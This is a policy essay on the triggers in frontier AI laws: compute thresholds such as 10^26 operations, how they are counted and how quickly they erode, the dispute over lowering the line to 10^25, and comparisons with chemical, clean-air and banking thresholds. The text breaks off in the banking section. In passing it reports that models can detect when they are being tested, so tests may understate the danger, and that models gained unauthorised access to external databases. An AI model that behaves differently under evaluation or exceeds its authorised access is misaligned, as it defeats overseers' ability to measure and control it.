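# Writing legal triggers for AI rules when timing, signs and developers are unknown

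## What a legal trigger consists of, and what lawmakers do not know

A legal trigger is the condition in a law that makes an obligation or a power apply. For example, if a plant emits more than a set tonnage of a pollutant, its owner needs a permit, and if a bank's assets pass a set sum, supervisors watch it more closely. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) also use triggers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The legislators had to pick that condition without knowing when dangerous abilities would appear in AI models, what signs would reveal them, or which companies would build the models.

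Four laws now set conditions of this kind for the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act, enacted in 2024, puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and European officials can also designate smaller models case by case, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, after amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds a yearly independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)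 says will be required from January 2028. In December 2026, only the European and Californian laws bind developers. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), and all three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, if any are adopted.

### Compute, weights and the frontier

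A current AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training uses arithmetic to adjust these numbers until the outputs are good. One arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, which Third Way compares to moving a bead on an abacus. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to make a model, and the laws use this total. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed.) A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, so developers spread the work over tens of thousands of chips.

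Inference compute is the arithmetic that a finished model uses when someone runs it. For years it looked like little more than a running cost, until developers found that models answer hard questions much better if they first work through many intermediate steps, which uses more inference compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) credits this method with much of the progress in late 2024 and early 2025, in models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. A law that counts only training compute does not account for this change.

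A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Because that level keeps changing, statutes use a number instead. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them, and nobody can recall the copies. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on part of the stronger model's ability for a fraction of the computation.

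### The six components

Any trigger has six components. SB 53's scope condition, whose wording AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, breaks down as follows.

| Component | In SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Quantity or fact observed | Operations used to train a general-purpose model, including later fine-tuning |
| Level | More than 10^26 |
| Person bound | Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, and has used or "intends to use" that much computing power |
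| Who decides that the condition is met | In practice the developer first; the Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties, may disagree in court |
| Consequence | Publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk; further duties for large developers |
| Rule for changing it | The state's Department of Technology recommends updated definitions every year, the first by 1 January 2027; the legislature decides |

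The number in the second row is a measurable proxy for the risk that worried the legislature. SB 53 separately defines that risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one where the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Nobody can measure that risk on the day a training run begins, but a developer can estimate the number of operations from the size of the planned run.

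Lawmakers can choose each component. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other quantities a law could use, including test scores, revenue, number of users and number of parameters. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has proposed regulating large AI companies as entities, partly because criteria tied to a model's characteristics may go out of date quickly. The words "intends to use" in the third row attach the duties at the start of a run, months before the count passes 10^26. SB 53 gives no official the job of declaring a model covered, whereas New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act as well as to enforce it.

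The 10^26 line is a scope trigger, which determines whom the law covers. An action trigger requires or permits a particular step once a developer is covered. Under SB 53, deploying a new frontier model is an action trigger, because the developer must publish its transparency report by then. Discovering a critical safety incident is another. A developer can be covered for a year without setting off either.

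Emergency powers, by contrast, let an authority act at once, largely on its own judgement of the danger, and the conditions for using them tend to be deliberately vague. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* places the order in the context of official alarm over Mythos, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. No frontier AI statute provided for such a step, so officials used a power from trade law. Emergency powers are attractive because they can cover situations lawmakers failed to foresee, but a developer cannot tell in advance what will trigger them.

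### Rules and standards

A trigger can be exact ("more than 10^26 operations") or it can leave a judgement for later ("a model that poses an unreasonable risk"). Lawyers call the exact kind a rule and the open kind a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the usual economic account of the choice, distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers work out a rule's content before anyone acts, while a court or agency works out a standard's content afterwards, case by case. A rule therefore costs more to write, because somebody has to do the research in advance, but less to apply. Which is cheaper overall depends on how often people use the law.

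Suppose a rule costs $2 million more to draft than a standard, in studies, hearings and expert time, but saves $50,000 in legal and technical advice each time someone applies it. The rule pays for itself after 40 uses. These uses include every court case and every time a developer asks whether the law covers a planned model.

On this count, frontier AI seems poorly suited to rules, because few companies train models of this size and none does it daily. A number that goes out of date also has to be replaced, so each version of the rule must justify the work of drafting it before the next version arrives. But Kaplow has a second argument, which favors rules: people who can easily find out what the law requires of them are more likely to comply. A company about to spend a great deal of money on a training run wants to know beforehand what the law requires. SB 53 leans toward the qualities that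 rules offer. It requires the Department of Technology, when recommending new definitions, to consider whether developers can apply them before training starts, whether they are simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

Real statutes mix the two. SB 53 uses a number to set its scope, but its requirement of a new report for any "substantially modified" model is a standard. It leaves large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial.

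### Two kinds of error

A simple rule can be over-inclusive, catching models that pose no serious risk, and under-inclusive, missing models that do. Some error of both kinds is unavoidable with a proxy. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the characteristics in question are usually continuous, so nothing changes in kind when a model crosses "some talismanic number", and that governments accept this in every other field. California's legislature acknowledged the problem of under-inclusion in SB 53, whose findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may call for more legislation.

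Moving the line reduces one error but increases the other, and a made-up example shows what this tradeoff depends on. Suppose 25 models a year fall between a low threshold and a high one, so only the low threshold covers them. Covering a model costs its developer $2 million in testing and paperwork. An uncovered model has some small chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and the law's duties cut that chance by a fifth.

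| Chance of disaster per model | Expected harm avoided by covering all 25 | Cost of covering all 25 | Cheaper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | $50 million | High |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | $50 million | Equal |
| 1 in 200 | $250 million | $50 million | Low |

In general, the low threshold is better when the chance of disaster, multiplied by the harm and by the share of it that the duty prevents, exceeds the cost of the duty. The right level therefore depends on the legal consequence, and a lighter duty can justify a lower threshold. If the law required only disclosure, at $100,000 a model, and disclosure cut the risk by just 2 per cent, the break-even chance of disaster would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

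Nobody has a reliable figure for the first column. A legislator who gives equal odds to the top and bottom rows should act on their average, about 1 in 390. At that chance, the low threshold avoids about $127 million of expected harm at a cost of $50 million. In this kind of calculation, the pessimistic estimate largely determines the result even for someone who gives it only even odds. Critics of low thresholds can fairly reply that the table leaves out small developers who give up and regulators who spend their time reading reports on harmless models.

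### Timing, signs and developers

Lawmakers lack that figure for three reasons, the first of which is that they do not know how soon the risks will arrive. Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report at Governor Newsom's request after he vetoed a stricter bill. Drawing on an international assessment by 96 experts, they found significant disagreement over whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with partial evidence for all three. Some experts thought AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control were decades away, while others expected them within a few months. The part of that dispute about hacking has since been settled. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) had reported that models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and had gained unauthorised access to external databases. The range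 of views on biological attacks remains a problem for anyone drafting a law.

Lawmakers also do not know which signs would show that a model is dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues warn that scores on exams written for people may be a poor guide to what a model can do in use. Models can also often detect that someone is testing them, so a test may understate the danger. Even a developer with full access to a model can be unsure. Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

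Lawmakers also do not know who the developers will be. The compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling, and Bommasani and colleagues give DeepSeek's R1 as an example. As it falls, more organisations can afford to build models that only a few could build before. Distillation and open weights increase that number further. A statute written around today's leading companies may therefore cover the wrong ones.

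These gaps produce what the international assessment calls an evidence dilemma. Measures taken early, on thin evidence, may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. Waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared, or make it too late to act if capabilities jump. Triggers are appealing because they seem to avoid this dilemma. The legislature decides today what will follow if a stated condition is met, and the rule burdens nobody until then. But somebody must state the condition today, and that requires some of the missing knowledge.

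SB 53 takes another route, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as generating evidence to inform later policy. It imposes fairly light disclosure duties now and leaves stricter measures until the disclosures justify them. John Bailey defends this order in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The argument is good, but the evidence comes mainly from developers whom the scope trigger already covers. Below 10^26 operations, SB 53 encourages incident reports but does not require them, so if the first warning comes from a small distilled model, California may well learn of it from the news.

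### Two tests for a trigger

In its comments on the draft California report, LawAI recommended definitions that track risk, are hard to circumvent, and are clear and flexible. Two narrower tests follow from the unknowns about developers, signs and timing.

A trigger passes the unknown-developer test if it reaches a developer whom the authority has not identified. An official list of named companies fails, even if officials choose the names well. SB 53's compute threshold does better because it covers any developer that fits a description. A start-up that nobody in Sacramento has heard of comes under the act on the day it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. But the authority also needs a way to learn that the developer exists, and relying on the developer to count its own operations correctly and report them honestly is a weak one.

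A trigger passes the gradual-onset test if it fires early enough for the resulting duty to prevent some of the harm when risk rises in small steps and no single event marks the change. A trigger that requires an accident fails if the danger builds for years without one. A numerical threshold can pass, because a slowly rising quantity will eventually cross it, but only if the quantity rises along with the risk. If models grow more dangerous through longer inference while their training compute stays flat, a threshold on training compute never fires.

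## Training compute as a trigger

All four frontier AI laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. The compute figure is available before a training run begins, while test scores, user numbers and revenue come later.

### Counting the operations

For a model that processes text, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is the unit of text that a model reads, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process a given token. In many recent models they are a small fraction of the total, because the developer divides the network into blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out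 how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Training the same model on 30 trillion tokens raises the total to 1.8 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, though the resulting model may be only modestly better. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 with a model this size would require about 167 trillion tokens, so in practice the developer would also make the model bigger.

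The other way to count training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run. If 25,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that speed, they reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days. In the same time, 2,500 chips reach 10^25. An outsider who knows the size of a cluster and the length of a run can use this to check a developer's figure, but only roughly, because they have to guess what share of top speed the chips achieved.

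Neither method specifies what counts as one operation. Chips work faster on 8-bit numbers than on more precise 16-bit ones. In a comment in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov puts the speed ratio at 2 on older chips and 4.4 on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. California's definition counts "integer or floating-point operations" without adjusting for precision. Two developers could therefore use the same chips for the same number of months and report totals that differ by a factor of two or more.

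### What the total includes and omits

Training has several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning then adjusts it with a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers now use much more compute on the later stages than they did when lawmakers first chose these thresholds, so it matters more which stages a rule counts toward the total.

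California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. New York and Illinois have adopted the same approach. The EU act's recitals list pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training. California's definition does not mention synthetic data. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token. If another model of the same size wrote 6 trillion of the 15-trillion-token model's training tokens, that would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations and bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. In California, the developer could argue that the operations used to generate the text do not count.

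Distillation leaves a bigger gap in a compute trigger. Training a student model with 20 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, even if its teacher took a hundred times as many. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) lists other ways to derive a capable model from an existing one with little compute, including pruning, which removes some of the weights, and quantization, which stores them less precisely.

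Companies that modify someone else's open-weight model are also hard to classify. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, such a company generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's safeguards.

Finally, the laws leave out inference. When the 100-billion-parameter model writes a 1,000-token answer, it uses about 2 × 10^14 operations. If it first works through 100,000 tokens of intermediate steps, it uses about 2 × 10^16. A billion of these longer answers would take 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU's training threshold, and no frontier law would count any of them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU act, the 2023 US executive order and Britain's voluntary code and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. It suggests that a capability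 needing 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can sample many answers or reason for longer. Those figures are illustrative, but it is well established that more computation at inference can reduce the training a capability needs. Software that lets a model use tools and keep notes between steps also adds capability without adding to the operations the laws count.

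### Two lines, a factor of ten apart

| Instrument | Line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| US executive order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Discussion draft in the US House |

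The American threshold comes from President Biden's order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. No model on the market had used that much compute. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order, but state laws kept the 10^26 threshold, though not the lower one. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for either 10^25 or 10^26.

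The two thresholds also have different legal effects. In Europe, crossing 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk that the developer can try to rebut. If the presumption stands, the developer must assess and reduce the risks as well as report on them, which is more than SB 53 requires of most developers above 10^26. Europe therefore applies the heavier duties at the lower threshold, although they cost developers more.

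New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute had cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's language.

The cost floor would have mattered more each year as hardware became cheaper. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 10^26 run described above costs about $139 million, so the floor would have exempted nothing at that scale. Once the price fell below about $1.44, some models above 10^26 would have dropped out of the law. Removing the floor prevented this. Removing the distillation clause narrowed the law's coverage, because that clause was the only provision in any of these laws written specifically for developers who copy a frontier model's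 abilities cheaply.

### The argument in 2024

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute correlates with capability, and so with potential for harm. A developer can also estimate it before training begins, at almost no cost, and outsiders can check it to some degree. They proposed using compute as a first filter. Regulators would use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then rely on evaluations and other evidence, rather than compute, to decide what a developer must do about a risk.

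Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from autumn 2024, added that if a law drops the compute filter and relies only on tests of dangerous capabilities, every new model needs those tests, which only large companies can easily pay for. A compute threshold that rises over time would limit the burden to a handful of developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The article also considered alternatives, such as counting users, but objected that many of them can be measured only after release.

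Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so the fixed thresholds governments were setting would not reliably track risk. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama about 7 × 10^23, roughly a fifth as many. Hooker also pointed out that developers can improve a model after training in ways that a count of training operations doesn't include.

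These positions conflict less than they seem to. Hooker compares models from different years, and a newer small model can beat an older large one even if the best models at any given time are those trained with the most compute. The first-filter argument depends on this link between compute and performance among models of the same period. Transformer explicitly relied on it, writing that frontier language models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute". The public record in 2024 supported that claim.

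### How many models cross each line

Most estimates of how many models cross each line come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. By mid-2025, it had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25. The first above 10^26 was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. The 10^26 line was meant for a few exceptional systems, but according to the Center for Data Innovation, Epoch projects that about 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

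These counts rest on estimates, because the leading companies keep their training compute secret. Epoch infers it from clues such as the size of a company's clusters. In December 2026, one company gave its own figure, which was lower than outsiders had assumed.

On 4 December, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models the company had released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier of capability, and some took considerably less than 10^26, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He accepted that publishing the figure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the matter too important to keep secret. According to backslashN, he later clarified that the figure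 includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining.

McCandlish did not name the models. Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations, while the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, are above it. If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53, since one model above the threshold is enough. The act does not require a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold, but Anthropic publishes safety reports on such models anyway.

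The disclosure undercuts the main premise of the first-filter argument. A filter can miss some risky models and still be useful if it catches the most capable ones, but most of a year's releases from one of the leading companies fell below a single threshold of 10^26. The statement covers only one developer, and McCandlish himself believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. The strongest models may also still be the ones with the most compute, as Nesov's guesses imply. Even so, lawmakers can no longer assume that a model near the frontier must be above the threshold.

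The new figures also weaken the complaint that the threshold will cover too many models. If outsiders have overestimated Claude's compute, they may have done the same for other models, and Epoch's projection of 200 models above 10^26 may be too high. By 2030, the law could still cover many large, unremarkable models while missing smaller, more dangerous ones.

### How quickly a line erodes

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 27 months, or 3.32 halvings.

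At this rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023 needed about 10^25 by January 2026. By December 2026 it needed about 3.7 × 10^24, which is also below the European threshold. LawAI had warned the drafters of the California report that efficiency gains could make compute thresholds obsolete.

The best available figure for 2026 is Nesov's rough guess that training methods that became available during the year cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. In his example, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer using the new methods could match it with 10^26. The implied halving time depends on how long the improvement took.

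| Basis | Halving time | Time for a line to lose a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024), slow end of range | 14 months | 46 months |
| Epoch AI (2024), central estimate | 8 months | 27 months |
| Nesov's threefold gain, if it took 12 months | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| Nesov's threefold gain, if it took 8 months | 5 months | 17 months |
| Epoch AI (2024), fast end of range | 5 months | 17 months |

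Eight months therefore still looks reasonable, but a cautious legislature should plan for five. There are also signs that progress is accelerating. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Measured capability did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so METR's figure does not convert into a halving time. McCandlish expects progress to quicken as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs stay the same size.

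A trigger could use pretraining loss instead of compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Such a limit would not weaken as pretraining became more efficient, because loss measures what the compute achieved. Responding for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a model's usable skill. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The comparison between models is rough, because the companies measure loss on different data and the test settings varied. A limit on loss alone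 could also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might create its own safety problems. A limit on training compute at least counts the operations used in reinforcement learning.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall in response to erosion depends on its purpose. If the law targets a fixed danger, such as a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as that ability requires less compute, by a factor of ten roughly every 27 months. If the law targets the newest models, because nobody yet knows what they can do, the threshold has to rise with the largest training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, which would mean raising the threshold tenfold every 20 months. At those rates, two thresholds that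 start at the same level would differ by a factor of 100 in less than two years, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes.

This helps explain why experts have recommended opposite changes. A group of researchers cited by Ansari advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Anthropic wants the United States to lower its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.

### The dispute over lowering the American line

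When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. In June 2026, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) instead proposed that federal law cover developers who train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework says that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall further and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

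By October, a draft bill from Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it translated the framework into legislative language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, attacked the 10^25 threshold in a post on 17 October. He wrote that some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

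Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. Sacks argued that a low threshold would favor established laboratories because compliance has fixed costs that small companies may be less able to absorb than rich ones. He also said that leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

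McCandlish's disclosure came four days later. If most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26, they are less than ten times above the proposed line, and some may be only just above it. Sacks's number may fit the very largest runs, but it does not describe the typical frontier model of 2026. Nesov guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for a model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027. McCandlish also answered the charge of self-interest, saying he expects the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because an efficient developer has more models between 10^25 and 10^26. This is plausible, but Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures to confirm it.

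Sacks's concern about startups is a good argument against a trigger based on compute alone. At $2 per chip-hour and the same efficiency as before, a run of 10^25 costs about $14 million. A well-funded startup can afford that today, and the price will probably fall, so his "eventually" is fair. But the June framework also includes a money test, which excludes a startup that spends $14 million on a training run but has neither $500 million in AI revenue nor a billion-dollar research budget. Most of the objection therefore doesn't apply if a federal bill keeps that test, but all of it does if a bill drops the test or Congress later removes it, as New York removed its cost floor.

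It is harder to say whether the duties suit the lower threshold. Anthropic's framework would require independent evaluation and a risk report every six months, which costs more than the disclosures in SB 53. A lower threshold with heavier duties makes sense only if models between 10^25 and 10^26 have become considerably more dangerous than they were in 2023. Judging by the efficiency figures, they appear to have. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a run of 10^25 in December 2026 achieves what 2.7 × 10^26 would have achieved when Biden signed his order, well above the threshold he chose.

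### The two tests

When regulators don't know who the developers are, the weakness of a compute threshold is still that it relies on developers' own reports. Ansari finds that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain has an independent technical way to check a reported total or to know whether a developer has disclosed every training run.

Cloud companies' billing records already show who used how many chips and for how long, but they don't cover privately owned clusters or reveal when a customer has split a run between providers. Software has distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy, though in tests where nobody was trying to hide the training. Counters built into the chips would provide better evidence. One estimate in Ansari's survey is that they would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

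Transformer argued that secret training was unlikely, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would hardly risk lying to the government about it. That argument is reasonable for a run of 10^26 in 2024. It is weaker for a run of 10^25 that needs 2,500 chips and costs $14 million, and it does not apply to a developer who distils or modifies someone else's model and stays far below the threshold. A compute threshold therefore reaches an unknown developer who trains a large model from scratch, if that developer is honest or the cloud provider is monitoring the run, but it misses one who builds on another company's model.

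A compute threshold does worse on the gradual-onset test. In 2023, capability and training compute still rose roughly together because training runs were getting bigger. Better algorithms and longer inference have since weakened that link, and reinforcement learning can raise capability far out of proportion to its share of the operations. A company could release five models in a row at 6 × 10^25 operations, each more capable than the last, without triggering an American threshold. By McCandlish's account, Anthropic came close to doing this for much of 2026.

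## What happened to numerical thresholds for chemicals, emissions, banks and chips

Lawmakers in other fields have used numerical thresholds for decades, long enough to see how they fail. Chemical laws set thresholds in tonnes, clean air laws in tons of pollutant, bank rules in assets, and export controls in chip speed. Officials chose these quantities because they could not measure the risk directly, as with the AI threshold of 10^26 operations.

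### Tonnage bands for chemicals

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, formally *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), requires a company to register a substance if it makes or imports a tonne or more of it a year. Companies must supply more safety data at higher tonnages, with each tonnage band adding to the requirements of the bands below it.

| Tonnes a year, per manufacturer or importer | What the company must supply |
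|---|---|
| 1 or more | Physical and chemical properties, with basic toxicity data for many substances |
| 10 or more | More toxicity data, including a 28-day animal study, and a chemical safety report |
| 100 or more | Proposals for longer studies, typically 90 days |
| 1,000 or more | Proposals for the longest studies, such as effects on reproduction and, in some cases, cancer |

Tonnage is a proxy for exposure, because the more of a substance companies sell, the more people are likely to breathe it and the more is likely to reach rivers. A company can get its tonnage from its own sales records before anyone has tested the substance, and it must tell the European Chemicals Agency as soon as it reaches the next band. The bands also avoid a single large jump in cost. A company that goes from 9 tonnes to 11 must do more work, but not the full set of tests. By 2018, the last deadline for existing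 substances, companies had registered more than 20,000, many of which had reached the market with little public safety data.

But tonnage does not measure toxicity. A company that makes 900 kilograms a year of a very toxic substance does not have to register it. The limit also applies to each company separately. If 20 importers each bring in 900 kilograms, 18 tonnes enter the market without being registered. A single importer of 18 tonnes would have to submit the data required for the second band.

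For many older substances between 1 and 10 tonnes, a company needs to supply data only on physical and chemical properties, unless the substance meets certain criteria for concern, according to Ireland's Health and Safety Authority. Those properties include whether the substance burns or dissolves, but not whether it causes cancer. Companies need a chemical safety report, which assesses how people can use the substance safely, only from 10 tonnes, according to Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, HSENI.

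The drafters knew that tonnage alone was not enough, so they also based the registration deadlines on hazard. *What applies after 31.5.2018*, from Cyprus's Ministry of Labour, lists the substances that companies had to register first, by November 2010. These included anything above 1,000 tonnes, known carcinogens from 1 tonne, and substances very toxic to aquatic life from 100 tonnes. This helped with known hazards, but a carcinogen that nobody has studied has no such classification, and at 5 tonnes a year REACH does not require the studies that would lead to one. EU officials can restrict a substance at any tonnage, but only after they find out that it is dangerous.

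### Tons of pollution under the Clean Air Act

REACH's bands still work roughly as their drafters intended. The thresholds in the US Clean Air Act stopped working when the law began to cover a pollutant Congress had not had in mind.

The Clean Air Act requires anyone building or substantially modifying a "major emitting facility" to get a permit and install the best available pollution controls. Congress defined such a facility as a plant that can emit 250 tons a year of any air pollutant, or 100 tons in certain industries. A separate program, Title V, requires an operating permit, generally for plants that can emit 100 tons a year. These thresholds suited pollutants such as sulfur dioxide, because only large plants emit 100 tons of them in a year.

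In 2007 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then limited greenhouse gases from cars, and concluded that the act's permit programs now covered these gases too. Burning fuel produces far more carbon dioxide than sulfur dioxide, so the boiler of an apartment block or a school can emit more than 100 tons of it a year. EPA estimated that applications for construction permits would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and that the number of sites needing operating permits would rise from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million.

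EPA tried to fix this with the Tailoring Rule of 2010. According to Justia's summary of *Util. Air Regulatory Grp. v. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2014), a site would need a permit for its greenhouse gases alone only if it could emit at least 100,000 tons a year. EPA had multiplied one of the statute's thresholds by 400 and the other by 1,000.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) rejected the change in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*. It held that the agency "lacked authority to 'tailor' the Act's unambiguous numerical thresholds", so only Congress could change them. Congress had designed both programs for a relatively small number of large sources, and EPA admitted that applying the original numbers to greenhouse gases would be inconsistent with that design. The Court concluded that greenhouse gases alone could not trigger a permit.

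The ruling had less effect on emissions than this suggests, as the Center for Progressive Reform argued in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*. The Court let EPA require greenhouse gas controls at any plant that already needed a permit for other pollutants. Those plants produced about 83 per cent of greenhouse gases from stationary sources, and the Tailoring Rule would have added only about 3 percentage points. The existing permit trigger happened to cover most of these emissions because plants that emit a lot of sulfur dioxide usually emit a lot of carbon dioxide too.

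The 100- and 250-ton thresholds stayed the same, but the legal meaning of "air pollutant" changed. A dispute over what counts as training could similarly change which models a compute threshold covers. If a court decided to include synthetic data, or some of the computation now treated as inference, the threshold would cover models that the legislature never considered.

### Asset thresholds for banks

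Congress did change the threshold for bank supervision, and one of the banks that benefited failed five years later.

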